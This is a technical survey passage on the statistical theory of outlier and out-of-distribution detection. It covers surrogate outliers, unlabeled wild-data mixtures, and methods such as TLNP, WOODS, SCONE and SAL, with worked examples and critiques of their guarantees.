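Kalan and Kpotufe construct surrogates with any exponent ρ ≥ 1. Test outliers are uniform between 0 and 1, surrogates have density ρx^(ρ−1) on the same interval, and ID data follow N(−1,1). Each rule flags the numbers between some cut-off c and 1. When a equals the probability that an ID point falls between 0 and 1, about 13.6%, the rule with c = 0 is best for both kinds of outlier.

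A rule with a cut-off c above 0 misses a share c of the test outliers and a share c^ρ of the surrogates. At c = 0.1, it misses 10% of test outliers, but the share of surrogates it misses is 10% for ρ = 1, 1% for ρ = 2 and 0.01% for ρ = 4. With ρ = 4, a sample of 1,000 surrogates would usually contain none below 0.1, so the mistake would not show up in training.

The density ratio is unbounded near 0 for every ρ above 1, but the density-ratio bound is still useful if it leaves out the poorly covered region, as described earlier. For ρ = 2 and a rule that misses 1% of surrogates, leaving out the numbers below 0.07 gives an upper bound of about 14% on the share of test outliers missed. The actual share is 10%. In this example, the exponent summarizes how quickly coverage thins out near the boundary.

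A learner with plenty of ID data could avoid the problem in this one-dimensional class by lowering the cut-off until the false-alarm rate reaches its limit, which happens when the cut-off is 0. In richer classes, many rules reach that limit, and the learner needs outliers to choose among them.

### How far surrogates can take a learner

Suppose the learner has n_S surrogates and n_T real test outliers, and its class has VC dimension d, at least 3. Kalan and Kpotufe prove that no learner can guarantee an average excess over the lowest possible miss rate that is smaller than a constant times

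min{ Δ + (d/n_S)^(1/2ρ), (d/n_T)^(1/2) }

This is a minimax rate, the best guarantee possible against the least favorable distributions with a given ρ and Δ. Δ is an upper bound on the excess miss rate of h_S itself, which is how much more often the surrogates' best rule misses test outliers than the test outliers' best rule does. It is a property of the distributions, unlike the sampling error Δ(n) used earlier. In the Gaussian examples, Δ can be 0 for the outliers around 9 and those around 1.5, but it must be at least 0.91 for those around −3 and at least 0.87 for those with a standard deviation of 0.1.

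The theorem applies to learners that, with high probability, keep their false-alarm rate below a limit slightly above a. It also holds when n_T is zero and when the learner knows P_in exactly.

For small d, the proof uses three inputs. ID data fall on each of the first two with probability a and otherwise on the third, and a detector is allowed to flag only one of the first two. Test outliers fall on one of those two with probability (1 + ε)/2 and on the other with probability (1 − ε)/2. Surrogates follow the same pattern with ε^ρ in place of ε. Flagging the wrong input raises the miss rate by ε, and the learner can tell from surrogates which input is right only if it can detect a difference of ε^ρ between the two probabilities.

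This is like finding which way a slightly biased coin leans. Detecting an imbalance of size b takes on the order of 1/b² tosses. If ε = 0.1, the test outliers split 55% to 45%. For ρ = 2, the surrogates split 50.5% to 49.5%, and detecting that imbalance takes on the order of 10,000 surrogates. For ρ = 4, they split 50.005% to 49.995%, and detecting it takes on the order of 100 million.

Coverage is nearly perfect throughout this construction, with a density ratio P_test/P_aux of at most 1.1, but the surrogates can still be almost useless. The best rule misses almost half the outliers, so a bound on the total miss rate doesn't show which of the two candidates is better.

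For d = 10 and 100,000 surrogates, with constants ignored and Δ = 0, the rate gives these values.

| ρ | Excess miss rate | Real outliers that would do as well | Increase in surrogates that halves the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 4 times |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 16 times |
| 4 | 0.32 | 100 | 256 times |

In every row, the same rule is best for both the surrogates and the test outliers, yet the value of a surrogate varies by a factor of 1,000. If Δ is positive, adding more surrogates also helps only up to a limit. With Δ = 0.05, about 4,000 real outliers are as useful as an unlimited number of surrogates.

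### Combining surrogates with a few real outliers

The rate is a minimum of two terms, so the ideal learner would use whichever dataset is more informative. Deciding that directly requires ρ and Δ. Kalan and Kpotufe's algorithm manages without them in three steps:

1. Among rules that respect the false-alarm limit on the ID examples, up to a small tolerance, find the one that misses the fewest surrogates.
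2. Among the same rules, find the one that misses the fewest real outliers.
3. Compare the two on the real outliers, and use the surrogate-trained rule unless it is worse by more than a second tolerance.

If the surrogate-trained rule is the better one, it passes the comparison with high probability. If it passes despite being worse, the loss is about as large as the error that would remain after training on n_T real outliers. The algorithm therefore attains the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. It isn't ready to run, however, because the second tolerance includes an unspecified constant. For d = 10 and 1,000 real outliers, that tolerance is about 0.22 times the constant. Finding the rule with the fewest errors is also computationally impractical for most classes.

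*Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe, 2025) turned the idea into a practical method called TLNP. It trains on real and surrogate outliers together and uses the real ones to set how much it relies on the surrogates.

The learner trains about a dozen networks, each with a different weight on the surrogates' loss, from 0 to 100 times the weight on the real outliers' loss. For each network, it adjusts the weight on ID data until the measured false-alarm rate is within a narrow band around a. It then keeps only the networks whose miss rate on the real outliers is within 0.5/√n_T (7 percentage points for 50 outliers) of the lowest. From these it picks the network that misses the fewest surrogates. Even if the surrogates are misleading, the chosen network is nearly as good on the real outliers as the best one.

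Like the minimax rate, the accompanying theorem includes the smaller of a surrogate term and a real-outlier term. It applies to a smooth loss instead of the miss rate, because networks can't train on the miss rate directly.

The experiments use tabular data on rare events rather than images. In the climate experiments, the outliers are cases of heavy rain, with real outliers from one location and surrogates from another. In the loan experiment, the outliers are borrowers who fall at least 90 days behind, with those aged 37 and over used as surrogates for younger ones. The Gaussian experiment draws surrogates and test outliers from the same distribution. The table shows the percentage of test outliers missed with 50 real outliers, 2,500 surrogates and about 4,000 ID examples. The false-alarm limit was 10% for loans and 5% for the rest.

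| Training | Rain, site 26 | Rain, site 38 | Rain, distant sites | Loans | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real outliers only | 29 | 26 | 40 | 83 | 60 |
| Surrogates only | 40 | 22 | 70 | 83 | 42 |
| Both, pooled | 39 | 22 | 72 | 84 | 42 |
| Better of two rules | 30 | 23 | 40 | 82 | 60 |
| TLNP | 26 | 18 | 37 | 57 | 45 |

The value of surrogates varies as the theory predicts. Training on rain at neighboring sites worked better than training on 50 real cases for site 38, but worse for site 26. For the distant sites, in the United States and Africa, a detector trained on 2,500 surrogates missed 70% of heavy rain, while one trained on 50 real cases missed 40%. Pooling the surrogates with the real cases made almost no difference to these failures, because the surrogates outnumbered the real cases by 50 to 1.

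TLNP was never far behind the best alternative, which is its main attraction for a builder who doesn't know how good the surrogates are. Its leads on rain were mostly 3 or 4 points, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points between runs. In the Gaussian experiment, its miss rate was 3 points higher than that of the methods that treated the surrogates as real outliers. If each of the 15 features has a mean of 0.5 for outliers, the best possible miss rate is about 39%, so 2,500 matching surrogates were nearly enough to find the best rule, while 50 real outliers were not.

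The loan result is harder to interpret. Neither dataset helped much alone, and pooling them didn't help much either, yet TLNP reduced the miss rate from 83% to 57%. A better balance between the two datasets could explain this. But TLNP also chooses among about a dozen trained networks, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of that choice from the benefit of the surrogates.

The row "better of two rules" is based on the 2023 algorithm, but it picks whichever rule does better on the 50 real outliers, without the tolerance that favors the surrogate-trained rule. This may be why it gained nothing from perfect surrogates in the Gaussian experiment, since the other rule was trained on those same outliers and has an unfair advantage when the two are compared on them.

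### When the ID data change too

Both algorithms assume that the ID examples come from the same distribution as the ID inputs the detector will receive in use. If a hospital replaces its scanner, a detector that stays within the false-alarm limit on the old ID images may exceed it on the new ones.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to this case. The learner has a few ID examples and outliers from the new conditions, and many of each from the old ones. It first collects the rules that do well on the small new sample. It then finds the lowest false-alarm limit, no lower than a, that at least one of these rules meets on the old ID data, and discards the rules that exceed it. Finally, it uses the old outliers to choose among the remaining rules, unless the old outliers conflict with the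 new ones.

In tests on heavy rain with 40 new examples of each kind and a = 10%, the method kept false alarms closer to the limit than training on the new data alone. It also missed less heavy rain when the old data were informative, and about as much when they weren't. With 40 ID examples, a measured false-alarm rate of 10% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so help in keeping to the limit is valuable. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to samples this small. With its parameter δ set to 5%, the guarantee holds with a probability of 80% and requires more than 15,000 new ID examples.

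### What only real outliers can reveal

Without real test outliers, n_T is zero and the builder has nothing to compare the surrogate-trained rule against. The guarantee becomes Δ + (d/n_S)^(1/2ρ), up to constants and logarithms. The builder knows n_S, but Δ and ρ depend on P_test. In the Gaussian example, the ID data and surrogates are the same whether the test outliers fall around 9, where Δ = 0, or around −3, where Δ = 0.91.

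Testing on a few real outliers can reveal the worst failures. The detector with its cut-off at 1.645 misses 8.8% of surrogates, so if test outliers were equally easy to catch, it would miss all five in a sample of five only about once in 190,000 tries. If the test outliers were instead around −3, it would almost certainly miss all five.

Measuring Δ takes many more real outliers. Suppose a detector misses 28 of 50. The surrogates may have led to the wrong rule, or the real outliers may resemble those around 1.5, where the lowest achievable miss rate is 56%. To tell which, the builder needs to know the lowest miss rate any rule in the class can achieve. Estimating it from real outliers alone leaves an error on the order of (d/n_T)^(1/2), which is 0.45 for d = 10 and n_T = 50.

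## What an unlabeled mixture reveals about its outliers

Labeled real outliers may be scarce, but wild data, the unlabeled inputs that a system receives in use, usually contain some. Dividing their distribution, P_wild = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out, by P_in gives

P_wild/P_in = (1 − π) + π · P_out/P_in

For any positive π, the left side increases with P_out/P_in. An ideal learner that separates ID data from wild data therefore ranks inputs in the same order as one that separates ID data from outliers, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the two tasks have the same best rule at every false-alarm limit. A mixture always shares a best rule with the outliers it contains, whereas surrogates share one with the real outliers only under special conditions. Scott and Blanchard (2009) gave an early version of this argument in *Novelty detection*, and Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) built a full theory on it in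 *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*.

Suppose the outliers in the five-cell example fall equally often in C and D and make up a tenth of the wild data.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_in | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| P_out | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| P_wild | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| P_out/P_in | 0 | 0 | 5 | infinite | undefined |
| P_wild/P_in | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | infinite | undefined |

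Both ratios rank D first and C second, with A and B tied for last. With a false-alarm limit of a = 0.1, either ratio leads to flagging C and D. The wild data don't help with E because they contain nothing from it.

Training a binary discriminator with wild data in place of surrogates can produce this ranking. Kliger and Fleishman (2018) show in *Novelty Detection with GAN* that the discriminator's ideal output falls as P_wild/P_in rises, so the inputs with the lowest scores are the most likely outliers. With equal weights, the ideal score s1 is 0.53 in A and B and 0.42 in C. Training on pure outliers would give 1 and 0.17, the same order with a much larger gap. At π = 0.01 the two scores are 0.503 and 0.490, and a network trained on a limited sample could easily get such a small difference wrong.

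Wild data can also expose outliers that a detector trained only on ID data would miss. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a detector which flags inputs that are improbable under the ID distribution is optimal only if outliers are spread evenly over the region where ID data fall. If every outlier fell in A, the most typical cell, such a detector would flag A last. A learner with wild data would flag A first, because the ratio P_wild/P_in would be about 1.07 in A and 0.9 in B and C. Each outlier in A looks normal on its own, but together they make A more common in the wild data than in the ID data.

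### From acceptance rates to miss rates

The same identity holds for any rule's acceptance rates:

wild acceptance rate = (1 − π) · (1 − false-alarm rate) + π · miss rate

Solving for the miss rate gives

miss rate = [wild acceptance rate − (1 − π) · (1 − false-alarm rate)] / π

In the example, we can calculate each rule's miss rate without labeled outliers. The rule that flags only D accepts 95% of wild data and all ID data, so its miss rate is (0.95 − 0.9)/0.1 = 50%. The rule that also flags C accepts 81% of wild data and 90% of ID data, so its miss rate is (0.81 − 0.81)/0.1 = 0.

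Dividing by π also magnifies the sampling error. With 10,000 wild inputs, the standard error of the acceptance rate is at most 0.005. The standard error of the estimated miss rate is then up to 0.05 at π = 0.1 and up to 0.5 at π = 0.01, even if the builder knows the false-alarm rate exactly.

A hundred labeled outliers would give the same worst-case error of 0.05, and a single one would give 0.5. N wild inputs give about the same worst-case error as Nπ² labeled outliers, although they contain Nπ outliers. When outliers become ten times rarer, a builder needs a hundred times as many wild inputs to keep the same precision.

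Blanchard and colleagues prove that the penalty also applies to learning. If a rule stays within the false-alarm limit and its wild acceptance rate is within 0.005 of the lowest possible, its miss rate is within 0.005/π of the lowest possible. This assumes that the class contains a best rule whose false-alarm rate is exactly a, which may require randomizing. For a class of finite VC dimension, a learner can consider the rules that flag about a fraction a of the ID examples and pick the one that accepts the fewest wild inputs. That rule's excess false-alarm and miss rates both shrink roughly as one over the square root of the sample sizes, but only the bound on the miss rate has the factor 1/π. The result holds for any P_in and P_out, even if they overlap, whereas finite VC dimension did not help a learner that had only ID data.

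Rare outliers matter less to an operator who cares mainly about the share of accepted inputs that are ID, because the bound for that share does not have the factor 1/π. At π = 0.01, a detector that accepts 95% of ID data and misses every outlier still accepts a stream that is 98.9% ID, though a high ID share is not enough if one missed outlier can be fatal.

At π = 0 the method fails because the two samples it is trained to separate come from the same distribution. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a small share p of artificial inputs to the wild data, spread uniformly over a region that contains the ID data. If the wild data contain no outliers, the detector then flags improbable ID inputs. If they do contain outliers, the artificial inputs add about p/π to the bound on the excess miss rate, or 0.01 for p = 0.001 and π = 0.1. A smaller p reduces this term but increases the detector's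 errors in the case without outliers, where they are multiplied by 1/p, or 1,000 in this example.

### Can the data reveal π?

Ranking inputs doesn't require knowing π, the fraction of wild data that is outliers, but computing a detector's miss rate does. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ID data and 14% of wild data. If π is 0.1, it misses (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 5% of outliers. If π is 0.2, it misses 50%.

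Even unlimited data may not determine π. In the five-cell example, the wild data would have exactly the same distribution if π were 0.2 and the outliers fell in A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.3, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.25. Half of those outliers would be indistinguishable from ID data. Jain, White and colleagues (2016), in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, prove that the possible ID shares form an interval whose upper end is the lowest value of P_wild/P_in. That value is 0.9 here, so π can be anything from 0.1 upward.

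The usual convention is to take the smallest possible π. This equals the true π if P_out/P_in reaches zero or gets arbitrarily close to it. For ID data from N(0,1) and outliers from N(3,1), it does, because the ratio approaches zero far to the left. If the outliers are instead centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio never falls below 0.5. The smallest possible π is then half the true one, and collecting more data doesn't change that.

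Any rule provides a lower bound on π:

π ≥ 1 − wild acceptance rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

For the detector that flags 5% of ID data and 14% of wild data, this gives 1 − 0.86/0.95, or about 9.5%. Blanchard and colleagues add margins for sampling error and turn the inequality into a confidence bound that holds for every P_in and P_out. If the bound is above zero, the builder can conclude that the wild data contain outliers.

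They also prove that no useful upper bound of this kind exists, except when the number of possible inputs is finite. For example, suppose a region contains one in a million ID inputs, and outliers never fall there but otherwise follow P_in. The smallest possible π is then the true one. But even if every wild input were an outlier, a sample of 10,000 would look just like ID data. An estimate of the smallest π can still converge to the right value as data accumulate, but there is no guarantee of how fast.

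**Positive-unlabeled learning.** This is the general study of training a classifier on labeled examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both. ID data are the labeled, or "positive", class here. The standard method, which Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) set out in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning under Covariate Shift*, extends the subtraction from miss rates to any loss:

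π · average loss on outliers = average loss on wild data − (1 − π) · average loss on ID data

All three averages use the loss that an input would have if it were an outlier. With this substitution, a learner can minimize its total expected error on the stream, instead of its miss rate under a fixed false-alarm limit, and can turn scores into probabilities. Both uses require a value for π. For example, an input in C has a 36% chance of being an outlier if π is 0.1 and a 43% chance if π is 0.2, though C ranks between B and D in both cases.

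The subtraction can go badly wrong with a flexible network. A network that memorizes the ID examples and flags every wild example would have an estimated miss rate of (0 − 0.9)/0.1 = −900%, and training would push the network toward this result. A common remedy is to keep the estimated outlier loss from falling below zero.

### Guaranteeing a detection rate

Limiting the false-alarm rate does not limit the miss rate, so it may be the wrong choice when missing an outlier is the more serious error. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) fixes the miss rate instead. Its motivating case is a survey of freshwater insects, where a classifier is trained on certain species and an expert inspects every specimen it flags. Biologists may be able to estimate reasonably well what proportion of specimens belong to other species, so the method takes π as given.

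It starts with any anomaly detector trained on ID data, and only chooses the threshold:

1. Score the ID examples and the wild examples. (The ID scores must come from parts of the detector that did not train on those examples.)
2. For each possible threshold, measure what share of each sample the detector accepts.
3. Use these two shares and π to estimate the miss rate.
4. Among the thresholds with an estimated miss rate of at most q, choose the one that flags the fewest ID examples.

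With at least

½ · ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

examples of each kind, the true miss rate is at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 7,900 examples at π = 0.5, 315,000 at π = 0.1 and 35 million at π = 0.01. The formula has no VC dimension because the detector is fixed and only its threshold varies. A poor detector gets the same guarantee as a good one, but it raises more false alarms.

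Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial nine-dimensional data, with outliers that differed from ID data in three or four randomly chosen dimensions. The table shows the average percentage of outliers caught when the target was 98%.

| Examples of each kind | π = 0.01 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.0 | 90.7 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 88.4 | 96.0 | 97.9 |
| 10,000 | 93.2 | 97.5 | 97.9 |

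The theorem's sample size requirement is very conservative. With π = 0.1, 95 of 100 runs using 10,000 examples achieved a detection rate that the theorem guarantees only with about 862,000. However, the false alarm rate in this setting averaged 8.8%, compared with 3.7% for the ideal threshold.

If the builder knows only an upper limit on π, the guarantee still holds, as long as the detector never accepts a larger share of wild data than of ID data. An overestimate of π makes the estimated miss rate too high, so the algorithm flags more than it needs to, sometimes far more. Suppose a detector separates ID data from outliers perfectly, π is 0.10, and the builder enters 0.11 with q = 0.05. A threshold that catches every outlier with no false alarms accepts 90% of wild data, which gives an estimated miss rate of (0.90 − 0.89)/0.11, or 9%. To bring the estimate down to 5%, the algorithm has to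 flag 45% of ID data.

The experiments show the same sensitivity. On six standard datasets, overestimating π by at most one percentage point raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. The guarantee therefore depends on a close upper limit on π, which the wild data can't supply without further assumptions. Liu and colleagues had not found a method that guarantees such a limit and left this as an open problem.

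### WOODS

Katz-Samuels and colleagues adapted Blanchard and colleagues' approach to neural networks that also classify. Their method, WOODS (for "wild OOD detection sans supervision"), solves a constrained problem:

- minimize the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts
- keep the false-alarm rate at or below a
- keep the classification loss at or below a limit τ

None of this involves π. The detector flags an input when its energy is above zero, so the same outputs serve for both detection and classification.

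Networks can't train on the share of accepted inputs because it changes in jumps, so WOODS replaces it with a sigmoid, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. For any input, the sigmoid losses for accepting it and flagging it add up to 1, as the corresponding errors do. The mixture identity relies on this property, so it also holds for the sigmoid loss.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for the two-class case. With high probability, the loss on outliers exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most a constant times (ε_n + ε_m)/π, where ε_n and ε_m are error terms for n ID and m wild examples. The false-alarm loss and the classification loss exceed their limits by at most a constant times ε_n. The error terms depend on how well the class of networks can fit random labels. Large networks can fit random labels perfectly, which would make the guarantee uninformative. Katz-Samuels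 and colleagues argue that penalizing large weights, training both tasks together and starting from an already trained classifier reduce this ability, but they don't show that the error terms become small.

The training method is the augmented Lagrangian, a standard way to handle constraints. If u is the amount by which a loss exceeds its limit, the objective includes a penalty of vu + (β/2)u², and a loss well below its limit stops influencing the network. Each epoch has three parts:

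1. The network trains on batches of ID and wild data to lower the wild loss plus the two penalties.
2. The multipliers v rise for limits that the network exceeds and fall for limits that it meets with room to spare.
3. If a loss exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance of 0.05, its β grows by a factor of 1.1 or 1.5.

Training thus adjusts the weights on the different losses automatically, whereas a builder using OE has to choose λ. In the experiments, a was 0.05 and τ was twice the loss of the starting classifier. The tolerance was also 0.05, so training enforced the false-alarm limit only loosely, but the reported FPR95 figures use a threshold set after training.

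In 2022, Katz-Samuels and colleagues studied the effect of π by mixing CIFAR-100 images with random web images. The table gives the FPR95 they measured, first on other images from the same web collection and then averaged over five other kinds of outlier.

| π | OE, same collection | WOODS, same collection | OE, other outliers | WOODS, other outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.33 | 62.48 | 75.37 | 59.12 |
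| 0.1 | 72.18 | 55.51 | 73.62 | 54.31 |
| 0.5 | 53.70 | 45.00 | 53.14 | 47.87 |
| 1 | 44.29 | 45.61 | 44.95 | 46.58 |

WOODS has a clear advantage over OE when most of the wild data are ID, but no advantage when they are all outliers. This makes sense because OE pushes the network toward uniform predictions on every wild input, including the ID ones, and has no constraint to limit the harm. WOODS's performance also declines much less as π shrinks than a 1/π penalty might suggest. But each training step drew new wild images from separate pools of ID data and outliers, so a small π did not limit the network to as few distinct outliers as a fixed wild collection would.

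The experiments also used labeled outliers to choose settings such as learning rates, which an operator with only wild data could not do. As a substitute, Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe setting each candidate network's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on held-out ID data, then picking the network that accepts the fewest held-out wild inputs. If one network accepts 88% of the wild inputs and another accepts 90%, the first misses fewer outliers whatever π is. At π = 0.1, its miss rate is 20 percentage points lower.

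### When the ID inputs have changed

The mixture identity assumes that the ID part of the wild data has the same distribution as the labeled ID examples. If the ID distribution has drifted, the effect of the drift is wrongly attributed to outliers. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% on the labeled ID examples and 6% on the ID part of the wild data. The formula counts the extra false alarms as detected outliers, so it underestimates the miss rate by (1 − π)/π percentage points, which is 9 points at π = 0.1 and 99 points at π = 0.01. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this error.

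Drift can also change the ranking. If a tenth of the ID inputs in the stream move from A to B, the current P_in is 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B. At π = 0.1, the ratio of wild data to old ID data is 1.2 in B and 1.4 in C, so C still ranks first. At π = 0.01, the ratio is 1.32 in B and 1.04 in C, so the learner flags B before C, although B contains no outliers.

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, treat such drift as a normal part of wild data. Their mixture has three parts:

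P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s)P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

The covariate part contains known classes in a new style, such as cars in snow for a classifier trained on cars in sunshine. The semantic part contains unknown classes, such as deer. A driving system should recognize the snowy car and reject the deer, but WOODS flags as many wild inputs as it can from either part. It raises the energy of these inputs by lowering all their class outputs, which also makes the snowy car harder to classify.

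In one test, the ID data were handwritten digits, and the wild data included 30% corrupted digits and 40% pictures of clothing. WOODS missed only 0.194% of the clothing and classified 97.88% of the clean digits correctly, but only 88.10% of the corrupted ones. On shifted CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 52.76%.

Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, changes one constraint by requiring nearly all ID examples to have energy below a negative level η instead of below zero. Training still pushes the energy of wild inputs above zero, but the network can't raise the energy steeply next to the ID data, so shifted inputs close to that data keep a low energy and a clear class. This raised accuracy to 96.51% on the corrupted digits and to 84.69% on the shifted CIFAR-10 images.

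The supporting theorem covers two classes and a fixed set of features. It assumes that every shifted input lies within a distance δ of an ID input of the same class, and that the difference between the two class outputs changes by at most L per unit of distance. Under these assumptions, the classifier labels every shifted input correctly if it labels every ID input correctly and η is below −log(e^(Lδ/2) + e^(−Lδ/2)). For Lδ = 4, this bound is about −2.02.

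SCONE has no labels separating snowy cars from deer among the wild inputs. It relies on shifted inputs being closer to the ID data than outliers are, so the margin could help a near outlier pass as ID just as it helps a snowy car. The theorem also concerns only classification. Bai and colleagues measure accuracy on ID and shifted inputs and the miss rate on unknown classes, but not the share of shifted inputs that the detector flags.

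Gabetni and colleagues instead want to detect the change of style itself, for instance to spot AI-generated images or a failing sensor. Their labeled data are ordinary images, and their unlabeled pool mixes ordinary images with corrupted, redrawn or artificially generated images of the same classes. Their method gradually labels the pool by comparing each image with its nearest neighbors, then trains a classifier on the result. With ImageNet as the ID data, its average AUROC was 98.20% when half the pool was shifted and 91.61% when only 5% was. An established positive-unlabeled method fell from 90.59% to 71.04% over the same change.

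This success can be a problem for anyone who wants to detect only unknown classes. A capable learner trained on wild data will find differences between the stream and P_in even if the classes are the same. Whether snow counts as an outlier depends on the system's purpose, so the builder has to decide that separately.

### When later outliers are different

The other premise is that future outliers resemble those already in the stream. Liu and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the share of outliers changes after training, but not if their distribution does. They consider this assumption reasonable for an insect survey but not for a system that faces an adversary, who can choose new outliers after seeing what the detector catches.

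Partial coverage makes the 1/π penalty worse. If P_test is at most B times P_out, the density-ratio bound adds a factor of B, so an error in the wild acceptance rate can grow by a factor of B/π. With B = 5 and π = 0.1, an error of 0.005 can become 0.25.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments give an idea of how much the match matters in practice. When the wild data contained the same kind of outlier as the test, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.53 over five kinds, at π = 0.1. When the wild outliers were random web images instead, the average over the same five kinds was 54.31. (The first set of networks also trained for twice as many epochs.)

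At π = 0.05, the mismatched average was 59.12. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the ID classes, averaged 59.63 on the same outliers without using any wild data. It was better than WOODS on house numbers (57.52 to 74.54) and textures (39.39 to 65.75).

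## Filtering outliers out of unlabeled data

WOODS trains on the whole mixture, although most of it may be ID data. The alternative is to first pick out the wild inputs that look like outliers, then train a detector on those alone. In 2024, Du and colleagues proposed SAL ("Separate And Learn"), which takes this approach and uses the gradients of an ordinary classifier to filter the inputs. They also proved bounds on the errors of the filter and the final detector.

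### Scoring wild inputs by their gradients

The gradient of the loss on an input has one number for each weight of the network, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. SAL has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on n labeled ID examples, and average the gradients of its loss over them.
2. For each wild input, compute the gradient with the classifier's predicted class in place of the missing label, and subtract the ID average.
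3. Find the direction v along which these differences have the largest sum of squared projections. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of differences.
4. Score each wild input by its squared projection onto v, and keep the inputs that score above a threshold T. About 95% of labeled ID examples should score below T.
5. Train a binary detector to separate the labeled ID data from the kept inputs, together with the usual classification loss.

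With the predicted class as the label, the loss and its gradient are small whenever the classifier is confident. The last layer's gradient for the predicted class is the input's features multiplied by f − 1, where f is the predicted probability. That factor is −0.01 at f = 0.99 and −0.4 at f = 0.6. The filter therefore relies on the classifier being less confident about outliers than about ID data. If the classifier confidently assigns an outlier to some class, the gradient is almost zero, so the filter misses it.

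Suppose a network has only two weights. After the subtraction, four ID inputs have the gradients (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and three outliers have (4, 3), (3, 4) and (2, −2). The squared projections add up to 51 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and to 11 along the diagonal through (1, −1), so the first diagonal is the direction v. Each ID input scores 0.5, and the outliers score 24.5, 24.5 and 0. A threshold of 1 keeps two outliers and no ID inputs. It misses the third outlier because that outlier's gradient, though longer than any ID input's, is perpendicular to v.

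Using several directions might catch such outliers, but in Du and colleagues' tests, averaging the score over six directions raised FPR95 on textures from 5.73 to 7.78.

Outliers may also be too rare to determine v. Suppose the wild data contain only the first two outliers and 100 ID inputs, whose gradients all have length 1 and lie along the diagonal through (1, −1). The sum is 101 along that diagonal and 49 along the other, so v now points along the ID gradients. Each ID input scores 1 and each outlier scores 0.5, so the filter discards both outliers.

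### What the theorems bound

Let R* be the lowest expected classification loss on ID data that the network could reach, and let β limit how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. With probability at least 0.9,

share of wild ID inputs kept ≤ 8βR*/T + sampling error

share of wild outliers discarded ≤ δ + sampling error

The bound on ID inputs follows from the fact that a smooth loss can't be low and steep at once. If the classifier fits ID data well, the average ID score is at most about 8βR*, so only a few ID inputs can score above T. (If the average is 0.1, at most 10% can exceed 1.)

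The bound on outliers depends on the discrepancy ζ. For any classifier with an ID loss close to R*, the average gradient on wild data must differ from the average gradient on ID data by more than ζ. Du and colleagues then set

δ = max{0, 1 − (0.98c²ζ² − 8βR*)/π} / (1 − T/M)

where M is the highest possible score and c is a constant below 1, which can be close to 1 if R* is small. They show that δ is zero if

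ζ ≥ 2.011 · √(8βR*) + 1.011 · √π

With R* = 0 and π = 0.1, ζ must be at least about 0.32. Because the wild data are a mixture, the difference between the two averages is π times the gap between the average outlier gradient and the average ID gradient. That gap must therefore exceed 3.2 at π = 0.1 and 10.1 at π = 0.01. In a test with textures as outliers and π = 0.5, Du and colleagues measured a discrepancy of 2.49, well above the required 0.71. But they measured it on trained networks, and the condition must hold for every classifier with a low ID loss.

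The proof of the outlier bound also contains a mistake. Du and colleagues divide the scores by M so that they lie between 0 and 1, but they don't divide the lower limit on the average outlier score. A small example shows that this matters. Suppose R* and all ID gradients are zero. Half the outliers have gradients of length 10 in the same direction, and the other half have zero gradients because the classifier is completely confident about them. The gap between the averages is 5, which satisfies the condition and allows ζ to be almost 0.5 at π = 0.1. Yet half the outliers score zero, so the filter discards them at any threshold.

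Restoring the missing division gives δ = (M − average outlier score)/(M − T), which is zero only if every outlier has the highest possible score, M. A large difference between averages is some evidence that outliers stand out, but it doesn't guarantee that nearly all of them do.

The final theorem concerns the detector's expected loss on ID data plus its expected loss on outliers. If no input can have a loss above L, then with probability at least 0.89

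detector's loss ≤ lowest possible loss + 3.5Lδ/(1 − δ) + 9(1 − π)LβR*/(π(1 − δ)T) + sampling error

The term with 3.5Lδ accounts for discarded outliers, so the problem with δ affects it too. The next term accounts for ID inputs that the filter keeps, and its factor (1 − π)/π is the ratio of ID inputs to outliers in the wild data.

The sampling errors grow with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of labeled images. The experiments use a network with about 2.2 million weights and 25,000 labeled images, so this factor is about 9.4. The bounds therefore show which quantities matter, but they don't guarantee any particular error rate for such a network.

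### Very small and very large π

When π is small, the outliers barely shift the average gradient, the sampling errors grow because they contain factors of 1/π, and even a good filter keeps mostly ID data. If T lets through 5% of ID inputs and π is 0.01, then filtering 10,000 wild inputs keeps about 495 ID inputs and at most 100 outliers.

Du and colleagues also expect the bound on discarded outliers to worsen as π becomes large. Part of their argument treats ζ as fixed while π grows, although a larger share of outliers also allows a larger ζ. The remaining reason is that the sampling errors contain 1/√((1 − π)m) for m wild inputs, which grows without limit as the number of wild ID inputs approaches zero. This is mainly a problem for the proof, because a pool of pure outliers doesn't need a filter, though using one can still do harm by discarding some of them.

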